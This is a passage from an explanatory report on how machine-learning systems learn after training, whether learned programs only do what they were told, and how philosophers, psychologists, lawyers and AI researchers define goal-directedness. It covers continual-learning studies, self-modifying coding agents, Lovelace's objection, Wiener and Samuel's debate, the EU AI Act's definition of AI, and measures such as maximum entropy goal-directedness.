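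The appointment message didn't contradict what the filter had learned about prizes, and one set of numbers can handle both messages. But one of those numbers is used for both, and the update was based on only one of the messages. In a neural network, a single weight may contribute to many skills.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) measured the effect in a language model. The researchers trained the model on 1,000 trivia facts at several learning rates, then tested it on those facts, unrelated factual questions, and school maths problems. The scores for facts and questions run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones. The maths column gives the loss, so higher is worse.

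| Learning rate | New facts | Unrelated questions | Maths loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 or lower | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12 |

The lowest learning rates had no visible effect. At 0.2, the score on new facts nearly doubled, but the model could answer almost none of the unrelated questions, and at 2 it lost everything. The model scored only 0.14 on the unrelated questions to begin with, so that score could not fall far, but the maths loss is also evidence that training damaged existing abilities.

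One remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which is how the spam filter classified all three of its messages correctly. This takes more computation and only works if developers have kept the old data. Sparse memory finetuning, the paper's proposed method, adds a large store of memory slots to the model and updates only those most relevant to the new material. It raised the score on new facts above 0.7 while the maths loss stayed below 1.5. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), also found little forgetting with sparse updates. Updating all the weights taught the model little and severely damaged its performance on maths problems.

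### Models that write their own training data

Students often learn more from writing notes on a lecture than from rereading the transcript. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a language model with 7 billion weights. Its method, SEAL, gives the model a passage and asks it to write notes listing the passage's implications. Training on these notes updates the model's weights, and the updated model then answers questions without seeing the passage. An outer loop of reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing the notes that lead to the best answers.

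Before this training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage raised that only to 33.5%. Training on the model's own notes raised it to 39.7%, or to 47.0% when the model wrote the notes after two rounds of the outer loop. Training on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. Better notes improved the score a lot, but the lead over GPT-4.1 is under one point.

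In a second experiment, a smaller model had to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. It chose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use, such as the learning rate. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. When it only saw the examples in its prompt, it solved none. Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with this kind of training, and it solved all of them with settings designed by people.

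SEAL only partly changes the answer to the question about data. The model writes its own training material, but people supply the passages and the questions that determine the reward. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), which builds on SEAL, points out that the model chooses only data and settings, while the operation that updates the weights is fixed. The model also still forgets. When Zweiger and colleagues gave it one passage after another, its performance on the earlier passages gradually declined.

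### Changing the weights during use

Test-time training updates a model's weights while it works on a particular input. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that does this as it reads. The model predicts each token of a document, compares its predictions with the actual text, and takes an ordinary gradient descent step after each batch of about 1,000 tokens.

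To limit forgetting and instability, the updates change only some of the layers in the last quarter of the network, and each of these is paired with a fixed layer that preserves what the model learned earlier. The original training also prepares the model for the updates by favoring starting weights that lead to good predictions after the model has read part of a text.

With 3 billion weights and documents of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer and ran 2.7 times faster. But when the researchers hid a passkey in a document of that length and asked for it, the standard transformer found it 99% of the time and the new model 6%. Attention keeps every token available, whereas the updated weights hold a compressed version of the text that preserves its general meaning but loses details such as a string of digits. The updates are also temporary, because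 the model returns to its original weights for the next document.

A model normally needs special training for this. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes an add-on for already released models. It raised scores on questions about long documents by 5.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 for Mistral-7B. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) instead aims to find one excellent solution to a single scientific or programming problem by training a model on that problem with reinforcement learning, for a few hundred dollars. The method set records on several problems, including code for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as earlier entries. It isn't designed to improve the model's work on other problems, so it is very different from an employee getting better at a job.

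Google's *Nested Learning* is more ambitious about retention. Behrouz and colleagues observe that when a standard transformer is in use, its attention responds to every token, but the layers that store long-term knowledge never change. Their experimental model, Hope, adds blocks between these extremes that update at different rates. If new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower one may still hold it and can pass it back. Another part of Hope produces its own learning rate and targets for each update, so the model has some control over how it learns, within a structure that people designed.

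The researchers tested this with two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, which a model had to learn from material supplied during the test. A model using ordinary in-context learning could handle each language separately, but when it studied them in sequence, the quality of its translations fell almost to the level it reached without the material. The version of Hope with the most levels nearly matched the results from separate study. However, on six tests of recalling details from short texts, the standard transformer beat Hope every time, by as much as 67.3 to 41.9. Behrouz and colleagues do not claim to have solved catastrophic forgetting. They attribute it to limited capacity, because a network that keeps taking in material has to discard something.

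### Systems that rewrite their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite any part of itself, including its method of improvement, once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are out of reach for realistic systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model in a simple harness, and repeats a cycle:

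1. Select an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Have it examine records of its failures, propose a new feature and write that feature into its own code.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language models were frozen throughout, so the gains came from changes to the harness, such as better editing tools and better handling of long texts. The agents could not modify the archive, the rule for selecting from it or the tests.

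They also could not modify the step that determined what to improve, which people had tailored to programming. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that step editable too. The system's score for designing a simulated robot's rewards rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of a standard reward. With the improvement step fixed, it reached only 0.213. The system's score for predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 0.710, but the first agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of that rise came from correcting the format. The system did not do significantly better than an older version that people had customised for each task.

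These results come closest to showing systems that alter their own learning procedure, and they do so without changing any weights. Several agents added persistent memory and a record of past performance to their own code, and these additions also helped when the researchers moved the agents to a new subject, grading maths solutions. But people still chose the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for selecting agents. Zhang and colleagues state that they have not shown improvement that speeds itself up. Other systems make such changes during a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while solving a software problem.

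### Whether memory counts as learning on the job

An agent with frozen weights can keep notes on its mistakes and make fewer of them the following week. Whether that is learning depends partly on how we define the word. If learning means a lasting change in what a system does as a result of experience, it shouldn't matter where the system stores the change, since people rely on notebooks too. The hyperagents' self-written memory is evidence that stored text can support improvement over many rounds.

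The opposing view is that notes give a model information but not new abilities. Behrouz and colleagues compare current language models to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones and so lives in a short window of the present. On this view, a long prompt widens the window, and a memory file is like a diary that the patient rereads every morning. But their theory also weakens this distinction, because it treats the original training as in-context learning on a huge scale, with all the training data as the context. Training and in-context learning then differ mainly in how quickly changes happen and how long they last.

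In experiments, prompts work better for exact facts, while weight changes work better for some other tasks. SEAL's model could understand passages in its prompt, but after training it answered fewer than half of the questions about them from memory. The prompt's advantage was even larger in the passkey test. Weight changes did better on learning two languages in sequence and on SEAL's puzzles, although the selection of puzzles favoured them. Notes therefore seem likely to be enough for a job that consists mostly of remembering clients and procedures, but less likely to be enough for one that requires a skill the model lacks. Sublime lists both long-term memory and the ability to adapt to new tasks among the traits that people expect of AGI. He explains the memory requirement as remembering earlier problems and solutions to avoid repeating mistakes, which a good set of notes might satisfy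 without any training.

The choice also affects how people can supervise the system. A supervisor can read an agent's notes and delete a wrong one, much as a programmer edits a faulty rule, but the weights don't store what the system has learned as separate entries that can be read and deleted.

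## Whether a learning program still only does what it was told

Every learning method described so far depends on code that people wrote. Programmers wrote the formula that updates the spam filter's weights, and AlphaZero's developers wrote the procedure by which it plays against itself. The argument that a machine does only what its makers told it to do is about a century older than the first learning programs, and this reliance on human code may seem to extend it to learned models, however impressive they are.

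### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace made it in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In 1949 the physicist Douglas Hartree quoted her in a book on calculating machines. According to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), he had been objecting to the phrase "electronic brain" since 1946, on the grounds that computers "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, named the argument "Lady Lovelace's objection" and tried to answer it. It has three steps:

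1. People wrote every instruction that the machine follows.
2. A machine that follows instructions originates nothing.
3. Therefore, the machine does only what people told it to do.

The conclusion that a machine "does only what people told it to do" is ambiguous. Suppose someone tells an assistant to open a safe by trying every combination in order. The assistant follows the instructions exactly and finds a number that the other person didn't know. The conclusion could mean that a machine never departs from its instructions, which is true of the assistant and of all working software. It could also mean that people specified the result, which is true of neither the assistant nor Deep Blue, whose builders did not know which moves would beat Kasparov.

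### Turing's reply

Turing doubted that people could meet the standard of originality in the second step. He wrote that nobody can be certain their own original work wasn't simply the growth of a seed planted by teaching. If instruction rules out originality in machines, it may do so in people too.

Turing also considered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. Machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked something out hastily and got it wrong. He thought the claim depended on assuming that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) discusses whether the machine itself can be surprised. People are surprised when something breaks with their ingrained habits, and on this view computers have no such habits. But a machine that is never surprised could still produce results that nobody specified.

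Turing's main reply was about learning. He suggested writing a fairly simple program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it, but might still predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary programming, the programmer aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at each moment. Turing thought this contrast made it strange to claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

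Turing didn't think that just any training would answer the objection. In a passage quoted in *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), he says that arranging a machine's experiences so that they build it into a form somebody had planned in advance is "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as putting a man inside the machine. The two-feature spam filter came close to this, because message C was added to its training data to correct a known fault. AlphaZero is a better example of what Turing wanted, because its developers couldn't have planned the details of play stronger than their own.

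*Turing* (2014), a retrospective on Alan Turing's work, argues that Lovelace's objection remains largely true because people still set the domain in which a machine's processes operate, even if learning can change those processes. This limits AlphaZero to choosing moves in a board game, but a language model can produce any text, including working code, so knowing its domain doesn't help much in predicting what it will do.

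The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* denies that computers think and argues that a computer is valuable because it "preserves our thoughts in executable form". This describes MYCIN well, because its rules came from specialists. A defender could extend the idea to language models by treating their weights as a compressed record of what people have written. It is harder to extend to AlphaZero, which had no human games to learn from. The program contains its engineers' thoughts about how to search and train, but the engineers had not thought of the moves it plays.

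### Wiener and Samuel

In 1960, in the journal *Science*, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel disagreed over the objection. Automation was spreading quickly at the time. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, counts seven general-purpose digital computers in American manufacturing in 1951 and 7,500 within ten years.

Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His evidence included checkers programs like Samuel's. He accepted that such a program could consider only a fixed list of factors. But it could learn to beat its programmer, and he held that its tactics and even its weighting of the factors showed originality.

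Wiener also conceded that people may always be able to understand a machine's behaviour eventually, but he worried that they would understand it too late to intervene, like a driver who reacts only after the car has hit a wall. If a bottle factory's program maximises production, the owner may go bankrupt, with six months of unsaleable bottles in stock, before learning that production should have stopped. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war would have to train on war games, because there would not be enough real wars to learn from. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules but destroy the country. Wiener therefore advised people to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

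Samuel replied that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes extracts from his reply. He writes that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that has not gone in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He argues that anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

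Samuel thus accepts both of Lovelace's premises and her conclusion. Wiener accepts the first premise for the program that the designers wrote, but rejects the second premise and the conclusion. Yet they could agree about the bottle factory. The machine carried out a person's order to maximise production, as Samuel would expect, and this bankrupted the owner. Wiener's warning about badly chosen purposes therefore doesn't depend on the machine having a will. Samuel's reply is stronger against another passage in Wiener's article, which compares advanced machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters.

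Much of Samuel's argument rests on the phrase "subsidiary intentions". His checkers program set its own weights, and he could say that they followed from his instructions. But if the programmer is said to have put in everything that follows from the instructions, even what he didn't foresee, then no working machine could be evidence against Samuel's claim. The claim would also give no assurance about what the machine will do. His choice between magic and an illusory will leaves out a common view in philosophy, that human choices are real even though they have physical causes.

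Samuel didn't change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described AI as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) pointed out that in 1952 Wiener had attributed the dangers of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not to any independent will, a view close to Samuel's own. He called Wiener's later concern about automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified", because computers had greatly benefited humanity. Those benefits were reasonable evidence about the computers of 1981, but few of those computers ran programs that learned.

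### The learning procedure as a fixed program

One argument in Samuel's favour is that the procedure that changes a model's weights is usually a fixed program. If W₀ stands for the starting weights, D for the training data and T for the training procedure, the final weights are:

W = T(W₀, D)

A trained model's output for an input *x* is f(x, T(W₀, D)), where f is the program that runs the model, T is the training procedure, W₀ is the initial weights and D is the training data. People wrote both f and T. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, but these can be included in D. A learned model then looks like an ordinary fixed program with an extremely long input.

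Turing had already dealt with this apparent paradox. He wrote that the rules describing how a machine learns stay the same, while the rules that change during learning are less ambitious and hold only temporarily. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because Congress can pass and repeal laws without changing the procedure for making them.

The formula also shows that T alone does not determine what the model does. With the labels on its first two messages swapped, the spam filter would learn from the same procedure to junk mail from friends. Whoever supplies the labels therefore has as much influence on the result as whoever wrote the procedure. With AlphaZero, even the training games come from written code, a random starting network and random choices during play. Programmers therefore supplied more of AlphaZero's inputs than of the spam filter's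 in a real inbox, where strangers write most of the messages. But they did not choose AlphaZero's moves, so tracing every input back to a programmer doesn't show that the programmer decided the behaviour.

### A frozen model as a table

Because a frozen model's weights stay the same, somebody could in principle list every input with its result and throw the model away. For the two-feature spam filter, after its training on all three messages, the list has four rows:

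| Contains "free"? | Known sender? | Probability of spam | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.33 | Deliver |
| No | Yes | 0.04 | Deliver |
| Yes | No | 0.52 | Junk |
| Yes | Yes | 0.09 | Deliver |

The table classifies mail exactly as the learned filter does, and a clerk could apply it by hand. An equivalent table for a language model would be much larger. A model that recognises 100,000 different tokens has 100,000ⁿ possible prompts of *n* tokens. For 16 tokens, roughly a dozen words, that is 10⁸⁰ prompts, about the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could build such a table, but the argument only requires that the model be equivalent to one. Looking up a row is about as mechanical as a task can be, so the model seems to be only following instructions.

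The equivalence doesn't distinguish learned models from written ones, because the three handwritten spam rules produce the same four actions. A system that keeps learning also has a table, with a row for every possible history of inputs instead of every current input. Someone who thinks that human behaviour follows from physical causes could imagine one for a person's replies in a short conversation. Having a table is therefore too common a property to show that a system only does what it was told. (Whether a machine that looked up answers in this way would understand anything belongs to the dispute over John Searle's argument about minds.)

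### Choosing, predicting and correcting behaviour

The four-row table doesn't show where its entries came from. In the handwritten filter, a person decided that a stranger's message containing "free" is spam. In the learned filter, people chose the features and labelled some messages, but nobody chose the 0.52. A clerk who copied out the table would write every entry without choosing any. The builders of a program that doesn't learn may also choose only some of its behaviour. MYCIN's builders wrote all its rules, but none of them decided it should accept a sample of amniotic fluid from a male patient.

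Predictability doesn't cleanly separate written programs from learned models. Someone can write a short program to print the digits of pi without knowing what the thousandth digit will be, while a learned filter with two features is completely predictable once someone has worked out its output for each of the four combinations. The programmer can, however, prove that the pi program will print the correct digit. A language model's developers can estimate how often it will answer certain kinds of question correctly, but they have no comparable proof that covers all its answers.

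The form a behaviour takes also affects how it can be corrected. Editing one row of the spam filter's table leaves the other three unchanged, whereas changing the bias would affect all four. In a language model's imaginary table, editing a row would correct the answer to one exact prompt but leave the same mistake for countless rewordings of it. The developer would need a change that carried over to similar prompts, which usually means further training.

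Turing treated correction as a test of learning. *Passed the Turing Test* quotes his prediction that a machine unable to learn would reveal itself by repeating the same sort of mistake, and could not "be corrected by argument from outside". A frozen language model falls between a machine that can learn and one that cannot, because a user can often correct its error by argument, but the correction lasts only as long as it stays in the prompt.

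### How the law draws the line

Legislators can't treat this as a question of degree, because a law needs to apply to some programs and not others. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on a definition of an AI system that the European Union later adapted. According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, the definition covered systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives" until 2023. The revision that year removed "human-defined" and described an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

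The OECD still holds that a system's objectives can always be traced back to a human, which is close to Samuel's view. But it adds that a system may develop implicit sub-objectives, and that engineers may not know which objectives are implicit in the training data. Its definition also includes systems that people largely wrote, such as Deep Blue. The OECD reasons that Deep Blue's programmed rules let it make legal moves, while its good moves came largely from its ability to reason about how the game might continue.

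The EU's 2024 AI Act uses very similar wording. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. Recital 12, in the explanatory preamble, equates adaptiveness with "self-learning capabilities" that let a system's behaviour change during use. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a model that stops learning before deployment still qualifies. The OECD explains that whether a system keeps adapting still matters to regulators, because assurance for one that does must cover every future version of the system, on any data it might encounter.

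Recital 12 also excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This sounds like the definition of a fixed program, but the same recital includes systems that draw conclusions from knowledge people have encoded. To help companies tell these apart, the Commission published draft guidelines in February 2025 and a final version in July. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. They give these examples, among others:

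| Example | AI system? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Yes | It learns patterns from labelled data |
| Language model trained to predict the next token | Yes | It learns from labels taken from the data itself |
| Early expert system for medical diagnosis | Yes | It draws conclusions from experts' encoded knowledge |
| Database search for last month's customers | No | It follows fixed, human-programmed rules |
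| Learned model that speeds up a physics simulation | No | It makes an established method more efficient |
| Chess program using minimax and a heuristic evaluation | No | It applies predefined rules without learning from data |
| Forecast based on last week's average temperature | No | It only estimates an average |

It is hard to find one principle behind these answers. Learning from data can't be the test, because the definition includes the medical expert system but excludes the learned model for physics. Reasoning from written knowledge can't be the test either. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that bring a system within the definition, yet it excludes the chess program, which uses minimax, a search method. Judging by the chess example, Samuel's checkers program would apparently have become an AI system only when he let it adjust its own weights.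 Deep Blue's status is unclear, because it relied mainly on search and a handwritten evaluation but also drew on grandmasters' games.

The spam filter causes a similar problem. The Commission's definition includes a filter trained on labelled emails but excludes systems that speed up or approximate "linear or logistic regression methods". The learned filter with two features is a logistic regression trained on labelled emails. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion covers only software for solving optimisation problems, and so not a spam filter. But the wording allows the opposite argument, since the Commission also excludes systems whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" can achieve.

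The Commission also treats many years of established use as a sign that a system is only basic data processing. That would make a method's age relevant to whether it is AI. Trained spam filters, for example, have been common since the early 2000s.

The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as covering both the development of a system and its use. Oddly, this means that the learned spam filter probably counts as an AI system because it was trained, while the handwritten one probably does not because people defined all its rules, even though both filters would take the same action on any given message. If a clerk replaced the learned filter with its four-row table, the table might still count, because training had produced the entries. There is a good reason to consider how developers built a large system, since this affects how well anyone can predict what it will do. That reason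 doesn't apply to these filters, because anyone can check all four possible inputs.

The Commission expects that the vast majority of systems that meet the Act's definition of AI will face no requirements under it. The Act concentrates on prohibited practices, high-risk uses and certain transparency duties, with separate rules for general-purpose models. A company that sells a spam filter may therefore never need to find out whether the filter meets the definition.

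## What it means for a system to pursue a goal

Legal definitions of AI refer to a system's objectives, and the OECD accepts that some of these may be implicit, but this doesn't help determine whether a particular system has an objective. So far, this report has called a system goal-directed if it pursues an outcome and adjusts its behavior when the way to reach it changes. Engineers, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have each tried to define this more precisely, and their definitions conflict even on simple cases.

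Four such cases are a thermostat, a heat-seeking missile, the chess machine Deep Blue and a digger wasp made famous by the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, inspects the burrow, and comes out to pull the cricket in. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. He repeated this about forty times, and she did the same each time. Fabre also found wasps in another colony that pulled the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions, but writers on the mind often leave this out.

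### Feedback towards an end state

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback. A system with negative feedback measures the gap between the current state and an intended state, and acts to reduce it. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) made this the basis of a general account of purposeful behaviour in animals and machines.

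The thermostat and the heat-seeking missile both easily qualify as pursuing a goal. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 detects the three-degree gap and switches on the heating. The missile measures the angle between its heading and the heat source, and turns to reduce it.

A marble in a bowl also ends up in the same place wherever it starts, so reaching an end state can't be enough to make a system goal-directed. The thermostat's switch responds to a measurement of the temperature, whereas nothing measures how far the marble is from the bottom. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early summary of the work, explains that the circuit in systems like the thermostat carries information, and that energy is irrelevant.

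The wasp passes the test for the cricket's position, because she corrects it every time, but she never corrects her failure to get any food into the burrow. Deep Blue fits only loosely. It observes the opponent's reply and moves again, but it may sacrifice its queen to win, which widens the gap to its goal on any simple measure of progress.

A harder problem for the definition is a goal whose object isn't there. Someone who left her keys on a train can search her house for them, but no signal from the keys guides her. A defender could say that she is reducing the gap between having no keys and having them. But then the intended state exists only in her mind, and feedback was appealing because it explained purpose without relying on anything that exists only in the mind.

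### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett instead explained goals in terms of prediction. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises his three ways of predicting what something will do. An observer can use its physical properties (the physical stance), what its makers designed it to do (the design stance), or the beliefs and desires a rational agent in its position would have (the intentional stance). For Dennett, a system has goals if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour successfully, and there is no further question about whether it "really" has them.

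Deep Blue is the clearest case of a system that pursues a goal. Kasparov could not have traced the signals through its chips during a game, but he could assume that it wanted to win and would see any simple threat. The missile also pursues a goal in this sense, at least for a pilot who needs to know where it will turn next.

The thermostat is a borderline case. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, mentions that Dennett sometimes applied the intentional stance even to thermostats, and "it wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts when the heating comes on. "It closes a switch below 20 degrees" predicts the same thing and also explains why a thermostat with a broken switch does nothing. For the wasp, "she wants to store food for her young" predicts her behaviour until someone moves the cricket. A rational agent with that aim would skip the fortieth inspection, so an observer then does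 better by treating the behaviour as a fixed routine.

### The devaluation test

Psychologists who study animal learning separate goal pursuit from habit. A person who sets off for work and finds herself driving to her old office is acting from habit, because she doesn't want to arrive there. In the laboratory, the standard procedure has three steps:

1. Train a rat to press a lever for food pellets.
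2. Away from the lever, let the rat eat the pellets and then make it ill, so that it no longer wants them.
3. Return it to the lever, but deliver no food.

If the rat now presses less than rats that still like the pellets, its pressing depended on wanting the food. If it presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit. Experimenters withhold the food in the last step because otherwise the rat could learn from experience that pressing now brings something unpleasant.

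Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found in the early 1980s that moderately trained rats pressed a lever less after the food it earned had lost its value. Adams also found that rats that had already made 500 rewarded presses kept pressing as before. The same movement can therefore be goal-directed in one animal and habitual in another, and watching the animals press the lever would not reveal the difference. Dickinson and Cecilia Heyes later argued that only strict laboratory conditions can test whether animals have intentions. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, take this to imply that approaching food is not in itself intentional.

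Applying the test to machines means changing the value of an outcome without retraining them. Deep Blue does well because reversing the sign of everything in its evaluation function would make its next search pick moves that lose pieces. The missile has no separate record of how much a hit is worth, so it would keep following the heat source even after its own side had declared a ceasefire. A thermostat changes its behaviour as soon as someone turns the dial, but it is debatable whether this changes the value of an outcome or just gives the device a different rule.

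Nobody has run exactly this procedure on the wasp, but the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends ran a similar one on a related species. He added or removed food in the nests. The wasp adjusted how much she brought if he did this before her morning inspection, but if he did it afterwards, she did not respond for the rest of the day. Her hunting therefore depended on the need for food, but she registered that need only during the inspection.

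### Acting differently when the effects change

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent if a change in the effects of its actions would lead it to adopt a different policy. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can step left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands where it intended 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and stepping left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, stepping left becomes the better choice. A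 mouse that learns this over repeated trials and switches is an agent in their sense.

The experiment can also distinguish a goal from a means. Suppose the experimenter now gives the mouse the same amount of cheese wherever it lands. A mouse that wanted only the cheese would stop responding to changes in the ice. If the mouse still adjusted its steps to end up on the right, it would seem to care about the position itself.

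The thermostat fails this test. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes wiring one to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that the colder the room gets, the more the thermostat cools it. Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The missile would similarly steer away from its target if a technician swapped the connections to its fins.

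They apply the same reasoning to trained systems. Reinforcement learning would produce a different policy in a different environment, so they count the training process as an agent. The finished policy in general is not one, because its weights no longer change. A frozen language model may be an exception, since it can read in its prompt that a command now has a different effect and choose another command. (How reliably such models do this is a matter for experiment.)

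Deep Blue is hard to classify as an agent or a non-agent. If tournament organisers let bishops move like knights, it would keep playing by the old rule. If its engineers entered the new rule in the part that generates legal moves, it would find new moves by itself, although its evaluation function would still give bishops the wrong value. Whether Deep Blue counts as an agent depends on whether this edit gives the same program new information or creates a different program. Kenton and colleagues require that an agent be aware of the change, which is easier to establish for a person because we can just tell them.

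Passing the test across many kinds of change takes a lot of knowledge. Levine explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that choose almost as well as possible under each of a large family of changes. Someone who knows such an agent's goal can use its choices to reconstruct an approximate model of the causes and effects that matter to it. Suppose an agent has to choose between treatments A and B, a hidden condition determines which one can work, and an experimenter varies the probability α that the condition favours A. If A cures a fraction *a* of the patients it suits and B cures a fraction *b* of the rest, the treatments are equally good when αa = (1 − α)b. An agent that switches to A at α = 0.4 is therefore acting as if *a* were 1.5 times *b*. The theorem doesn't show that the agent stores this estimate anywhere in particular.

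The table compares the four definitions.

| System | Feedback | Intentional stance | Devaluation | Changed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Barely, since a simpler description works as well | Only if the dial sets a value | No, unless its designers are included |
| Homing missile | Yes | Yes | No | No, unless its designers are included |
| Digger wasp | Yes, for the cricket's position | Until someone moves the cricket | Partly | Mostly not, though some of Fabre's wasps adapted |
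| Deep Blue | Loosely | Yes | Yes | Only if engineers enter the change |

The columns differ because a system can be flexible in one respect and rigid in another. The missile can follow a moving target but can't adjust if its fins work backwards. People wrote most of Deep Blue's program by hand, yet it does better on devaluation than many learned policies would, because a policy that maps observations directly to actions has no separate value to change. So whether a system's behaviour was written by people or produced by training doesn't settle whether the system pursues a goal.

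### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The verdicts in the table are yes-or-no judgements with qualifications. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better someone can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random:

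MEG = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( ln q(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here *s* is what the system observes, *d* is what it then does, and *n* is the number of options. The sum covers all its decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. Each *q* is a model of how a system with that goal would behave at some level of competence. For a single decision, the models have this form:

q(d | s) = e^(βU(d,s)) / Σ e^(βU(d′,s))

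U is the utility, a number that measures how well an action serves the goal, and the sum in the denominator runs over all options *d′*. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β rises the best option becomes increasingly likely. Among all policies with the same average success, the model is the most random (it has the highest entropy), so it assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its level of skill. The calculation uses the β that best predicts the system's behavior.

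MacDermott and colleagues' simplest example is another mouse, which sees cheese on its left or its right with equal probability and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose that the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also does so 80% of the time, which requires β = ln 2, because e^(ln 2) = 2, e^(−ln 2) = 0.5 and 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. The same calculation works for other mice:

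| What the mouse does | Best model's chance of going towards the cheese | MEG for getting cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 100% | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 80% | 0.19 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 0 |
| Always goes away from it | 0% | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 50% | 0 |

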